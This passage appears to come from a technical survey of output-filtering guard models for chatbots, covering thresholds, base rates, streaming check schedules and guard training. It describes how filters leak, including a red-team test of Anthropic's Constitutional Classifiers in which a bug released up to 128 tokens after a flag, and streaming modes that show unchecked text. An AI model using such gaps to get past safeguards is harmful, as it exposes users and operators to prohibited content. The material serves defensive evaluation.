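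The developer Eisele (2026), in *Shieldstral with Quarkus LangChain4j*, uses this to put one chat model behind two products, a public support desk and an assistant for security researchers. A plan for simulating credential stuffing (trying stolen passwords in bulk) is legitimate in an isolated training lab but alarming at a help desk. Eisele keeps a separate policy for each product in a configuration file and uses the same guard weights for both.

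To train a small model to follow whatever question it receives, *Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to rewrite safe texts so that each broke one rule but not a closely related one. For example, a rewritten text about setting a place on fire while people sleep counts as "yes" for physical violence and "no" for the related category. With public safety data alone, the guard caught 46% of violations on a set of policies it had not seen. Adding the rewritten pairs raised this to 95% but lowered precision (the share of its flags that were right) from 91% to 76%. Averaging the weights of several versions of the model raised precision to 92%, while the share of violations caught fell to 86%.

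The gpt-oss-safeguard models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) recommends a policy with instructions, definitions, criteria for what does and does not violate it, and four to six short borderline examples. It advises against words like "generally" and "usually", and suggests a policy length of 400 to 600 tokens, though the model can handle about 10,000. The verdict can be a 0 or 1, or a record with the violated rule and a short rationale.

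Such a rationale helps a moderator who has to review the decision, but it may be wrong. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain made-up content that does not reflect the policy. OpenAI also gave the models several policies at once and counted a text as correct only if the verdict was right under every one. The larger model scored 46.3% and the smaller one 43.6%. These scores understate the models' accuracy on individual policies, since a guard that was right 93% of the time on each of ten policies, with independent errors, would score 48%. Still, OpenAI says that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labels can beat gpt-oss-safeguard, and recommends considering them for complex risks. Reading the policy at run time is most useful when the rules change often or labelled examples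 are scarce.

### A general model as the judge

An operator can also use an ordinary language model as the judge instead of a specialised guard, as NVIDIA's demonstration bot does. This needs no training and works with any policy. The main drawback is that nobody has set the model's strictness, which varies greatly.

Hu gave general models about 1,400 items, half of them harmful, from seven benchmarks and had them choose between two lettered options, flagging or not flagging. Llama-3.1-8B flagged 85% of the harmless items. OLMo-2-7B, a model of similar size, flagged 10% of them but missed 54% of the harmful ones. OpenAI's gpt-5.4-mini was more balanced, flagging 9.7% of the harmless items and missing 19.4% of the harmful ones. When Hu swapped the letters for the two options, the main direction of error reversed in 4 of 12 combinations of model and benchmark.

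Most of these models are small and old by the standards of late 2026. A side result in the same paper suggests that stronger models do much better. To check the labels, Hu had GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 judge 150 of the items under each benchmark's own policy. His reported figures imply that each model agreed with about 94% of the labels, while the best of the tested moderators was 86% accurate. The two large models were given the policy, which presumably explains some of the gap. Running a frontier model on every answer would also cost far more than using a guard with 3 billion parameters.

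### Stringing checks together

Most filters use more than one judge. *NeMo Guardrails* (2023) introduced NVIDIA's toolkit for combining them, in which the developer writes the checks in configuration files outside the model. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Configuration* groups these checks, called rails, by when they run: on the user's input, on retrieved documents, during dialogue planning, before and after tool calls, and on the model's output. The output rails include a self-check by a language model, checks for factual accuracy and hallucination, masking of personal data, Llama Guard, and NVIDIA's content safety model.

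The self-check that stopped the reply about the company slogan is an output rail. To set it up, the developer adds "self check output" to the list of output rails in one file and writes a prompt for it in another. When the draft is finished, the toolkit inserts it into that prompt and sends the result to a language model as a separate call. In the slogan exchange, this was the third call, after the input check and the draft itself. The model returned "Yes", which the toolkit treats as "block", so the draft was stopped. If the model had returned "No", the draft would have moved on to the next rail on the list. The toolkit records each completion, so a developer can print the verdict afterwards to trace a bad block.

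This rail returns a word rather than a score, so it has no threshold to adjust. To make it stricter or more lenient, the developer has to rewrite the prompt and test it again. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* says its sample prompts are only a starting point.

When any one of several checks can block a draft, adding checks reduces misses but increases false positives. Suppose two guards each miss 10% of harmful answers and wrongly block 1% of harmless ones. If their errors were independent, the pair would miss 1% and wrongly block about 2%. Real guards are often trained on the same public data and probably miss many of the same texts, so the gain is likely to be smaller.

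In a cascade, a judge that needs little computing power checks every text and passes only the suspicious ones to a judge that needs more, which decides. OpenAI does this for biology and self-harm, using small classifiers that rarely miss relevant content in front of an internal reasoning model. Even so, safety reasoning took up to 16% of total computing power in some of OpenAI's recent launches. *SafeChat* (Pereira, 2026) describes a similar system for moderating chat messages at the delivery company DoorDash, with fast internal models for the obvious cases and a language model for the rest.

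### How current guards compare

Published comparisons mostly report F1. With $P$ for precision and $R$ for recall, which is one minus the miss rate,

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The following scores for judging answers come from Mistral, which ran Shieldstral at its default threshold and gpt-oss-safeguard at its highest reasoning effort. The test-set sizes are from Calvi and colleagues, who kept the test items out of Shieldstral's training data.

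| Test set (number of items) | Shieldstral, 3B | gpt-oss-safeguard, 20B | Qwen3Guard, 8B | Nemotron 3.5, 4B | Llama Guard 4, 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildGuardTest (1,725) | 80.4 | 80.7 | 79.6 | 77.6 | 66.8 |
| BeaverTails (3,021) | 85.0 | 83.8 | 85.9 | 83.3 | 69.8 |
| Aegis v2 (1,928) | 87.2 | 75.2 | 86.2 | 84.9 | 64.7 |
| Qwen3GuardTest (1,059) | 82.9 | 85.0 | 84.2 | 80.0 | 60.6 |
| PolyGuard, 17 languages (29,240) | 78.3 | 80.0 | 78.1 | 75.3 | 54.6 |

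Llama Guard 4 is clearly behind. The first three models are so close on most rows that the choice between them should rest on something other than these scores. With a thousand test items, a gap of a point or two may well be chance. Size evidently matters less than training. On policies new to Shieldstral, gpt-oss-safeguard kept a modest lead, with an F1 of 94.1% against Shieldstral's 91.3%.

Guards with similar F1 scores can differ widely in how often they flag harmless content, the error that operators notice most. *Exstill* (2026) compared two guards of its own with four public ones on 72,229 items from 21 benchmarks in six languages. The larger of its two guards, with 4 billion parameters, stayed within one F1 point of the Qwen3Guard model of the same size, which was the strongest in the comparison. But it flagged 9.8% of harmless content, less than half as much as that Qwen3Guard model.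 Gpt-oss-safeguard and the two Qwen3Guard models ranged from 17.8% to 29.2%. Like Mistral's, these figures are the maker's own. The two comparisons also rank gpt-oss-safeguard differently, since it ties for first on average in Mistral's but trails the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard in *Exstill*.

Guards differ much more in speed than in accuracy. *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) reports a benchmark run in which the guard of that name took a median of 14.3 milliseconds per text and Shieldstral about 14.7, while Qwen3Guard with 8 billion parameters took 152.7. The absolute times do not apply to other machines, and HiveTraceGuard-Pro took 32.8 milliseconds with different server settings. Smaller guards were not always faster, since one with 1 billion parameters took 20.5 milliseconds and another with 0.6 billion took 37.2.

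The compute a guard needs depends on its size and how much text it generates. Shieldstral fits on a single 16 GB graphics card and generates one token. Gpt-oss-safeguard is nearly seven times as large and may generate a long chain of reasoning before its verdict, so OpenAI advises against running it on everything.

### Scores on unfamiliar text

A guard's score on public test sets is a poor predictor of its accuracy on other kinds of text. Young (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks*, tested ten guards on well-known prompts and on 145 newly written ones. All ten did worse on the new prompts, and the guard with the best overall score was less than half as accurate on them. Young suspects that public test prompts had leaked into training data. Leakage may explain the drop, but many of the new prompts were also harder because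 they disguised a harmful request as research or business. The test covered requests rather than answers, and the new set is small.

The kind of task can matter as much as the novelty of the text. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) set each guard's threshold so that it flagged at most 10% of harmless records. Llama Guard 4 then caught 83% of the harmful records in a test on decomposition, where a user splits a harmful goal into innocent-looking steps, but only 49% in a test on injected instructions. Qwen3Guard caught 69% and 24%, respectively. Giving Llama Guard 4 the benchmark's own rules instead of its built-in categories raised its figures to 89% and 52%.

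Many models now produce a long reasoning trace before the answer, and some products show it to users. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Shield*, had experts label 800 answers and 800 traces from four such models and ran existing guards on both. Every guard did worse on the traces. The largest drop was 35.2 F1 points, for the original Llama Guard on text from Grok 3, and Llama Guard 4 fell from 44.7% to 29.3% on the same model's text. Traces are long, and a harmless conclusion can follow a harmful step in the middle. An operator who displays traces needs a guard tested on them.

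### Setting the threshold

Suppose a chatbot gives 1,000,000 answers, of which 100 are harmful. The guard catches 95% of harmful answers and has a false-positive rate of 0.1%, far better than any of the rates in *Exstill*. It blocks 95 harmful answers. It also blocks 0.1% of the 999,900 harmless ones, which is about 1,000. The share of blocks that are right is

$$\frac{95}{95 + 1{,}000} \approx 8.7\%.$$

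More than nine blocks in ten hit an innocent answer. In general, if $\pi$ is the share of answers that are harmful, precision is

$$P = \frac{\pi R}{\pi R + (1-\pi)f},$$

where $f$ is the false-positive rate. Public test sets contain a large share of harmful items, often around half, and there the same guard would look superb. On a balanced set its precision would be 99.9% and its F1 97%. On the million answers its F1 is 16%, although nothing about the guard has changed.

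A cascade reduces this problem by having a second judge read only the answers that a first guard flags. Suppose 100 of a million answers are harmful, and a first guard that uses little compute catches 99 of them and flags 2% of the harmless ones. The second judge then reads about 20,100 answers. If it confirms 95 of the harmful ones and wrongly confirms 1% of the others, the filter blocks 95 harmful and 200 harmless answers, so 32% of blocks are correct. The 1% may be too low, because the second judge's false-positive rate will probably be higher on harmless answers that the first guard flagged than on ordinary text.

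Whether 1,000 wrong blocks are too many depends on what each error costs. Hu compares moderators by the expected cost per item,

$$C = (1-\pi)\, f + \pi \lambda\, m,$$

where $m$ is the miss rate and $\lambda$ is the cost of a miss, measured in false positives. Lowering the threshold makes the filter block more, so $m$ falls and $f$ rises. Here are three possible settings for a guard on the million answers, with invented but plausible rates:

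| Threshold | Harmful answers caught | Harmless answers blocked | Blocks that are right | Cost if $\lambda = 10$ | Cost if $\lambda = 1{,}000$ | Cost if $\lambda = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 80 | 100 | 44% | 300 | 20,100 | 200,100 |
| Medium | 95 | 1,000 | 8.7% | 1,050 | 6,000 | 51,000 |
| Low | 99 | 10,000 | 1.0% | 10,010 | 11,000 | 20,000 |

Lowering the threshold from high to medium catches 15 more harmful answers but wrongly blocks 900 more harmless ones, or 60 for each extra catch. The change is worthwhile if a miss is more than 60 times as bad as a wrong block. Lowering the threshold again, from medium to low, adds 2,250 wrong blocks per extra catch. An operator might accept that to stop instructions for a biological weapon but not to stop swearing, so each rule should have its own threshold. If a miss were no worse than a wrong block, even the high threshold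 would do more harm than good, because it wrongly blocks 100 answers to stop 80 harmful ones.

The same reasoning gives a formula for the threshold when the guard's score is calibrated, meaning, for example, that nine in ten texts with a score of 0.9 are harmful. Raw scores are seldom calibrated. All six open general models that Hu examined in detail were overconfident, and the dedicated guards were better on average but still not perfectly calibrated. A standard fix is to divide the log-odds of the score by a constant, called the temperature, fitted on labelled data. Hu's general models needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. A raw score of 0.99 becomes 0.85 at a temperature of 2.7 and 0.62 at 9.0. This rescaling does not change how texts are ranked, so it cannot make a guard better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones.

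If the calibration set was half harmful, the score also has to allow for how rare harm is in live traffic. The odds that an answer with score $s$ is harmful are then $\frac{s}{1-s}$ times $\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$. Blocking is worthwhile when those odds exceed $1/\lambda$, that is, when

$$\frac{s}{1-s} > \frac{1-\pi}{\pi\lambda}.$$

If one answer in 10,000 is harmful, the threshold should be about 0.99 when a miss is 100 times as bad as a wrong block, and 0.91 when it is 1,000 times as bad. The common default of 0.5 is right only when a miss is about 10,000 times as bad. Test sets tend to contain more borderline harmless texts than ordinary traffic does, so the formula probably sets the threshold somewhat too high. It is a starting point until the operator has scores from real traffic.

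Many operators set the threshold by deciding how many wrong blocks they can tolerate. *Gate AI* (2026), a security vendor's report, gives results at two thresholds, one that keeps false positives to 1% on held-out data and one that maximises F1. The first is more sensible for rare harms, though a 1% false-positive rate still means 10,000 wrong blocks per million harmless answers.

### What to measure on live traffic

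A false-positive rate of 0.1% is hard even to verify in advance. *COGNIT-Guard* (2026) reports a rate of 0.42%, based on one wrong flag among 238 harmless items, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.3%. To show with 95% confidence that a rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs about 3,000 harmless items without any wrong flags. Those items should come from the product's own traffic, so the natural first step is to run the guard without blocking anything and record its scores. Eisele's application has an endpoint that returns the score for this kind of calibration, and DoorDash tests new rules on past messages before using them.

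Wrong blocks are easy to count once the filter is live. The guard in the example blocks about 1,095 answers per million, and a reviewer who spends a minute on each could read them all in 18 hours. By reading a random sample of 200, the reviewer would estimate the share of correct blocks at about 9%, plus or minus 4 points.

Misses are much harder to find. Only 5 harmful answers are left among nearly 999,000 that passed, so a random sample of 10,000 would have about a 5% chance of containing one. Sampling heavily just below the threshold and lightly elsewhere, then weighting the results, is more efficient. If reviewers read one in a hundred of the answers in some band of scores, each miss they find there stands for about a hundred. This sampling cannot reveal harmful texts that the guard confidently scores low. To find those, the operator needs user reports and a set of known violations to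 run through the filter periodically, adding new ones as attackers change their methods.

Reviewers can also take over the least certain decisions. When Hu set aside the half of the items on which Gemma-2-9B was least confident, the error rate fell from 17.3% to 8.4% on the remaining half. Reviewing half of all answers is impractical when there are a million of them, but reviewing a narrow band around the threshold is feasible. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tries to choose the cases better by using a second model to predict which of a guard's verdicts are wrong. On datasets not used in that model's prompts or training, the paper's best methods were 10 to 26 percentage points more accurate than trusting every verdict. The benefit was generally smaller for better guards.

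The operator should keep all of these figures separately for each rule, product and language, since Mistral warns that Shieldstral's reliability varies across languages and subject areas. A jump in the share of blocked answers may come from an attack, a new kind of customer or an update to the chat model, and the operator can only find out which by reading the blocked answers. The operator should also set the threshold again after any change to the guard or its policy wording, because the same score may no longer mean the same thing.

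## Deciding when to check: the whole answer, chunks or single tokens

After choosing a judge and a threshold, the operator must decide when to check the answer. A filter can hold the whole answer until the check is finished, release it in checked chunks, show the text immediately while the check runs in the background, or check each token as the model writes it. This choice determines how long the user waits, how often the judge runs and how much violating text reaches the user.

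### One answer under four schedules

Suppose a model writes an 800-token answer at 100 tokens a second, which takes 8 seconds. Chunks are 200 tokens long, and checking a chunk or the whole answer takes 50 milliseconds. The token-level guard is faster and scores each token in the 10 milliseconds the model needs to write the next one.

Exposure also depends on how much of a violation the judge needs to detect it. The table gives the worst case for judges that need one violating token and 30, assuming the answer stays harmful once it turns harmful.

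| Schedule | Wait before the first word | Guard calls | Worst exposure if the judge needs 1 token | Worst exposure if it needs 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hold the whole answer | 8.05 s | 1 | 0 tokens | 0 tokens |
| Release checked chunks | 2.05 s | 4 | 0 | 29 |
| Show first, check each chunk behind | 0.01 s | 4 | 205 | 234 |
| Show first, check every token | 0.01 s | 800 | 1 | 30 |

When the filter holds the whole answer, the user sees an empty screen for eight seconds and then gets either the full answer or the fallback. For a program that can't act until it has the complete answer, the check adds only a 50-millisecond delay.

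When the filter checks the answer in chunks, a chunk of about 150 words appears every two seconds. Someone who reads 250 words a minute needs over half a minute for each chunk, so after the first wait the filter stays well ahead of the reader. If a chunk fails the check, the text stops at the end of the previous chunk, quite possibly mid-sentence.

Under the two show-first schedules, text appears as it would without a filter. In the chunk version, the guard first checks the text after 200 tokens, and the model generates another 5 while the guard runs, so 205 violating tokens can appear on screen before the text stops.

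With a judge that needs 30 tokens, the last column makes checked chunks look hardly better than token-by-token checks. The averages are very different, though. The chunk filter leaks only when the violation starts in the last 29 tokens of a chunk. If a violation is equally likely to start anywhere, the average exposure is about 2 tokens, while the token filter lets out the first 30 every time. Shrinking the chunks to 10 tokens cuts the first wait to 0.15 seconds but raises the average exposure to about 25 tokens. A token filter can get its exposure down to zero by displaying everything 30 tokens late, which costs 0.3 seconds. (How far such a delay can guarantee anything is a question for the theory of these filters.)

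Each guard call may reread the answer from the start. For an 800-token answer, checking every 200 tokens means reading 2,000 tokens in total. Checking at every token means reading 320,400, and at 50 milliseconds per check, the 800 checks would take 40 seconds if run one after another. A token-level guard therefore has to store and reuse its earlier work. *PGuard* (2026), a report from Alibaba, describes a guard that reads the activations the chat model already computes as it writes. On a model with 122 billion parameters, this added between 0.82% and 2.26% to the total running time. The guard can also update its stored state at every token but produce a score less often, such as at every tenth token. Because it needs access to the chat model's activations, only someone who runs that model can install it.

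A slow guard cannot be used with most checking schedules. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) timed a guard that writes out its reasoning at about 10 seconds per verdict, and one that answers in a single pass at 68 milliseconds. The reasoning guard needs longer than the 8 seconds the whole answer takes, so it could not keep up with a stream, but it could check a finished answer or give a second opinion on a suspicious one.

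### What the vendors offer

Microsoft, Amazon and NVIDIA all let developers choose whether to check text before or after the user sees it, but their defaults differ.

Microsoft's *Content streaming* says that Azure OpenAI by default collects text in a buffer, checks it and releases it in chunks. The alternative, Asynchronous Filter, sends every token immediately. Microsoft guarantees that the signal to stop will arrive within about 1,000 characters of the violating text. That is roughly 250 tokens of English, or two and a half seconds in the example above.

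In a sample from the documentation, a user asks for the lyrics of "Hey Jude" and the service streams them. The service then reports that a stretch of nearly 1,000 characters has passed the checks for hate, self-harm, sexual content and violence. A moment later, the check for copyrighted text flags the same stretch and the stream ends, but the application has already received the flagged text. Microsoft warns that text flagged in this way may fall outside its Customer Copyright Commitment, a promise to defend customers against copyright claims. It also strongly recommends that applications read the moderation messages and redact what they have already displayed. Each message includes `check_offset`, the position up to which the text is fully moderated, so an application can tell which displayed text is still unchecked.

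When Microsoft first announced the asynchronous filter, only customers with approval to modify their content filters could use it. Now any customer can switch it on, and developers may be strongly tempted to, because buffered output looks like a fault. AI SDK's troubleshooting page for developers, *Azure OpenAI Slow to Stream*, lists the complaint that streaming from Azure is "slow and in big chunks" and says some users reported fixing this by switching to the asynchronous filter. But developers who switch no longer check text before users see it. The page also points to a function for smoothing the stream, which seems better to try first because it leaves the filter unchanged.

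AWS's *Configure streaming response behavior to filter content* describes much the same pair of modes for Amazon Bedrock Guardrails, the filter in Amazon's cloud service for language models. The synchronous mode, which is the default, scans each chunk before releasing it. The asynchronous mode sends chunks immediately and blocks later ones if it finds a violation. It cannot mask sensitive information, such as a phone number, because masking has to change the text before it is sent. For Bedrock's agents, AWS's *StreamingConfigurations* (2026) sets the default interval between checks at 50 characters. At that interval, an 800-token answer of around 3,200 characters requires about 64 calls.

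NeMo Guardrails holds the whole answer unless the developer turns streaming on. Once streaming is on, NVIDIA's *Output Rail Streaming Configuration* gives three settings that matter here:

| Setting | Default | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| `chunk_size` | 200 tokens | How much new text each check covers |
| `context_size` | 50 tokens | How much of the previous chunk the check reads again |
| `stream_first` | True | The user gets each chunk before the check runs |

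The second check therefore reads tokens 151 to 400, while the user receives only tokens 201 to 400. The overlap helps with a sentence that crosses a boundary, but not with a procedure whose two revealing steps are 300 tokens apart, because no single check reads both. NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* says that chunks of 200 to 256 tokens give better context for tasks such as detecting hallucinations, while chunks of 128 are faster but risk missing violations that cross a boundary.

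NVIDIA warns that with `stream_first` on, the user already has the tokens when a rail blocks them. The stream ends with an error message, and the application has to handle the text already on the screen. For maximum safety, NVIDIA suggests chunks of 300 tokens, an overlap of 75 tokens and `stream_first` off. In the example, the user would then wait about three seconds for the first text.

With the default streaming settings on Azure or Bedrock, an operator gets text that a guard has already checked. Turning on streaming in NeMo Guardrails and keeping the other defaults results in the behavior described in the third row of the first table.

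### Why more looks mean more false alarms

If a guard has probability $q$ of wrongly flagging a harmless text at one look, and the looks are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in $n$ looks is

$$1 - (1-q)^n.$$

A filter with a false-positive rate of 0.01% per check stops 0.04% of harmless answers if it checks each one 4 times, and 7.7% if it checks each one 800 times. Over a million harmless answers, that is 400 wrong blocks compared with 77,000.

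Checks on the same answer are not independent. The prefixes at tokens 400 and 401 are almost the same text, and a guard that passes one will nearly always pass the other. If the verdicts effectively changed only every 40 tokens, there would be about 20 independent checks and a false-alarm rate of 0.2%. Depending on how correlated the checks are, the rate can range from 0.01%, if all 800 always agree, to at most 8%, the sum of the separate rates. An operator has to measure where in that range a guard falls.

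Results from Yu and colleagues suggest that the effect can be large. They ran Llama Guard 3 after every sentence of the answers in their own test set, which had 683 harmless and 517 harmful answers. It flagged 59.4% of the harmless answers at some point. On the finished answers its F1 was 91.8%, which implies that it wrongly flagged at most about 14% of the harmless ones. Repetition is probably only part of the reason for the difference, because this guard, unlike most streaming guards, was not trained on prefixes.

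As a precaution, the guard in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) flags an answer only when two consecutive tokens look unsafe. *Predict, Don't React* (2026), a paper on another streaming guard, uses the same rule in its tests. If the guard's errors on neighbouring tokens were independent, the rule would cut the 7.7% to less than 0.001%. The real gain must be far smaller because neighbouring tokens are so alike, but the rule lets through only one more token. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard scored about two points below the version that reads whole answers.

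Another option is a cascade, in which a second check runs only when the first raises an alarm. *FreoStream* gives the example of a guard that stops at the word "overdose" in a passage on preventing overdoses. After an alarm, its own filter predicts how the answer will continue, reasons about the whole and blocks it only if the second verdict is also "unsafe". On four sets of sensitive but harmless requests, this reduced the average rate of wrongful blocking from 28.4%, for the small guard it started from, to 7.2%. The chat model keeps writing during the reasoning, so if the filter shows text immediately, users can see more unsafe text before the answer is blocked.

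With either remedy, the operator still doesn't know how many harmless answers the filter will stop in total. To know that, the operator needs a threshold that accounts for all the looks together. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) states the standard in a general setting, calling a monitor $\alpha$-valid if the probability that it *ever* raises a false alarm is at most $\alpha$. *Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* (2026), which is about spotting AI-generated video, gives a simple way to meet this standard. The operator takes the highest score that each harmless item reaches at any look and sets the threshold from the distribution of those maxima.

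For a text filter, the operator could run the guard over 10,000 harmless answers on its real schedule, take each answer's highest score and set the threshold just above all but the ten highest of these. About 0.1% of similar answers will then trigger an alarm. The operator doesn't need to account for the correlation between checks separately, because the highest scores already reflect it. Much longer answers would need a new calibration, since more checks create more chances for a false alarm. The resulting threshold is higher than one for a single check, so the filter will miss more violations or catch them later.

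*Detect Early, Escalate Rarely* also describes a method that needs no fixed length. It uses a running measure of evidence $E_t$ that starts at 1 or less, never goes negative and, on harmless material, is never expected to grow. A result called Ville's inequality then gives

$$P(E_t \ge 1/\alpha \text{ at any time } t) \le \alpha.$$

A gambler who starts a fair game with one coin has at most a 1 in 1,000 chance of ever holding 1,000 coins, and the same reasoning applies here. To build such a measure for prose, however, the designer needs to know how a guard's scores behave on harmless text in general, and a sample of past answers gives only a rough idea of this. The percentile method is probably more practical.

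### Checking sentence by sentence

Yu and colleagues designed SentGuard as a compromise between long chunks, which keep the user waiting, and single tokens, which often mean little by themselves. The chat model writes into a hidden buffer. When a punctuation mark completes a sentence, the guard, a 4-billion-parameter model, reads the request and the entire answer so far while the chat model writes the next sentence. If the text passes, the application displays the completed sentence, so the user is always one sentence behind the model.

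The program that splits the text into "sentences" also cuts at commas, and it has no special treatment for decimal numbers or web addresses. The average piece was only 10 tokens long.

Because the guard works while the model writes, most of its running time costs the user nothing. If a guard call takes $D$ seconds, a sentence has $c$ tokens and the model writes $v$ tokens a second, each sentence before the last adds a delay of

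$$\Delta = \max\left(0,\ D - \frac{c}{v}\right).$$

The guard took 36 milliseconds per call. At 100 tokens a second, 10 tokens take 100 milliseconds, so $\Delta$ is zero and only the last check adds delay. Over an average answer of 16 sentences, pausing the chat model for every check would have added 576 milliseconds, while overlapping the checks with generation added 36. At 320 tokens a second, the guard fell slightly behind and the added delay rose to about 100 milliseconds. Yu and colleagues calculated these figures by replaying stored answers, and a busy server could well be slower. In the 800-token example, SentGuard would show its first words after about 0.14 seconds and make 80 calls.

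Across five test sets, SentGuard caught an average of 90.5% of harmful answers within the first two sentences. It wrongly flagged an average of 7.41% of harmless answers at some point, with rates ranging from 4.5% to 15.2% across the sets. On one of the harder sets, a token-level version of Qwen3Guard raised slightly fewer false alarms than SentGuard (4.0% against 4.5%) but caught only 53% of harmful answers within two sentences, against SentGuard's 89%. Stopping early also saves computing power. On that set, SentGuard needed less than 5% of a harmful answer to flag it, so the chat model generated about 450 fewer tokens per answer.

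A false-alarm rate of 7.41% is more than 70 times the 0.1% rate that made most blocks wrong in the earlier example of a million answers. It would be far too high for a general chatbot, even if ordinary traffic set off somewhat fewer false alarms than these test sets. The single-pass guard in *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* also raises too many false alarms. When it screened answers sentence by sentence, it interrupted 95.0% of the harmful ones and withheld 87.7% of the harmful text, but it also interrupted 28.5% of the harmless answers.

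The early detections may also make these guards look better than they are. That paper explains them by noting that harmful answers establish their content in the first sentence or two. Likewise, of the harmful answers *PGuard* detected, it flagged 86.3% within the first tenth of the text. In test sets like these, a guard can do well by judging the opening and, in effect, the request. An answer that turns into a synthesis route after several innocent paragraphs is a harder case, and these averages show little about how well guards handle it.

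### A flag that did not stop the text

A filter can also fail after the judge has assessed the answer. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's test of a filter meant to keep a model from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The output classifier scores the answer at every token and halts the stream when a score passes the threshold. Anthropic invited 405 people to break the system and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to find one.

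One report seemed to describe such a method. An investigation found that the classifier had flagged the harmful content, but a bug in the surrounding software let participants receive up to 128 more tokens, or close to 100 words, after the flag. In the worked example, this bug would raise a token-level filter's exposure from 1 token to 129, more than half that of the show-first filter that checks only every 200 tokens.

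Testing the classifier alone could not have revealed this bug, because it affected only what happened after the classifier had classified the output. Sharma and colleagues conclude that red teams should attack the deployment software as well as the classifiers.

An operator can run a basic version of this test without any attackers. The operator sets the filter to block a harmless but unusual phrase, gets the model to write it in the middle of a long answer, and records the time of the flag and every character that reaches the user's device. The test should include slow connections, several users at once and any route by which text leaves the system, such as tool calls or a second copy of the stream. It also answers questions that the documentation leaves open. The diagram in NVIDIA's configuration guide shows the toolkit collecting 200 tokens before it passes them to the user, even with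 `stream_first` on, whereas NVIDIA's *Stream Smarter and Safer* describes the tokens going out as the model generates them. In the worked example, the user would wait two seconds longer if the diagram is right.

### Taking back text already on the screen

Operators who show text before the guard has checked it often plan to delete it if the guard flags it, as DeepSeek's app did. Yu and colleagues state that released content cannot be withdrawn from the user. This is true when the user is an attacker, who can record the stream with a few lines of code and keep the text after the application deletes it.

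Deletion may work better with an ordinary reader than one would expect from the token counts. At 100 tokens a second, a model fills Azure's window of 1,000 characters in about two and a half seconds, while a person reads perhaps ten words. An insult or a graphic description deleted that quickly may do little damage. But deletion also draws attention, as it did in DeepSeek's case. Deletion doesn't help in a voice product, because the user has already heard the words. A program that acts on partial output, for example by running code as it arrives, may act before the output is retracted.

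When Anthropic's classifiers stop a stream, the application still has the partial answer, and deleting it from the screen does not delete it from the conversation. The developer must remove or rephrase the turn that caused the refusal before continuing, or further refusals will follow. The refusal also arrives with the status code of a successful response, so an application that checks only for error codes would leave the partial answer on the screen as if it were complete.

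### Which schedule for which harm

For weapons instructions, the filter should hold the whole answer until the judge has checked it. The danger may become clear only when the judge reads several steps together. The likely adversary also records everything, and nobody can undo the disclosure. Checking the whole answer also suits factual errors in medical or legal answers, where a later paragraph may contradict or correct an earlier one. OpenAI recommends checking the complete answer for work where compliance is critical, and Microsoft advises its buffered mode for customer-facing chatbots in regulated industries.

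Personal data can do harm within ten tokens. A pattern check can find phone and card numbers, so a short buffer is enough for these if it is longer than the longest item to be caught. The buffer also allows the filter to mask them. Abuse, sexual content and encouragement of self-harm usually harm the reader within a sentence or two, so checking each sentence is reasonable if the guard's false alarms are tolerable. Larger chunks would mean fewer checks and so fewer chances for error.

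Showing text before checking it is defensible when a few seconds of exposure do little harm, as with swearing in an internal tool. Microsoft gives internal development tools and creative writing assistants as examples. When a model copies text such as song lyrics, a late stop still prevents most of the copying, and a single line matters less than the full lyrics, but the operator may lose the vendor's legal protection for the part already shown.

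One product can use several schedules. OpenAI may delay streaming for a user who seems to be violating its policies, and it currently focuses on suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. It runs additional checks before returning the response, and if the response fails them, the user sees no tokens. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* tells users that a notice about such a check does not by itself mean they have broken a rule. If a service held back 1% of its answers, and all of them were like the one in the example, the average wait would rise by only 0.08 seconds. An attacker whose requests look innocent would still get the fast schedule.

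## Training a guard to judge an unfinished answer

A filter that checks an answer before it is finished needs a judge that can score a prefix, but most training data have labels only for whole answers. Suppose two training answers share the opening "To synthesise this compound, you would first need", which is harmless in itself. One continues with a textbook overview and has the label 0 (harmless), while the other continues with a working procedure and has the label 1 (harmful).

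The usual training loss, binary cross-entropy, is $-\ln p$ when the guard gives a harmful text a probability $p$ of being harmful, and $-\ln(1-p)$ when it gives that probability to a harmless one. If the designer copies each answer's label onto all its prefixes, a score of 0.5 minimizes the loss on the shared opening. In general, the score that minimizes the loss is the share of training answers with that opening that turn out harmful. This estimate is accurate for the training data, where perhaps half the answers are harmful, but far too high for live traffic.

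The designer therefore has to decide what the score of a prefix should mean.

| Meaning of a high score | Label for each prefix | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The text has already broken the rule | Safe until the harm starts, unsafe afterwards | Qwen3Guard-Stream |
| This answer will turn out to break the rule | The whole answer's label | Constitutional Classifiers |
| Likely continuations break the rule | The average verdict on several sampled endings | StreamGuard |

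*Predict, Don't React*, the paper that introduced StreamGuard, gives the example "To build a bomb, first you must". Qwen3Guard's labels would count this prefix as safe because it contains no instructions yet, but StreamGuard's would give it a high score because most ways of finishing the sentence are harmful.

### Matching the loss to an irreversible stop

Anthropic trained Constitutional Classifiers, the filter whose red-team test exposed the 128-token error, on whole-answer labels. Sharma and colleagues started with a "constitution", a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For example, it permits explaining high-school chemistry but forbids explaining how to purify restricted chemicals. They used a model without safety training to write requests and answers for each kind, then translated, paraphrased and disguised these texts to make the training set more varied.

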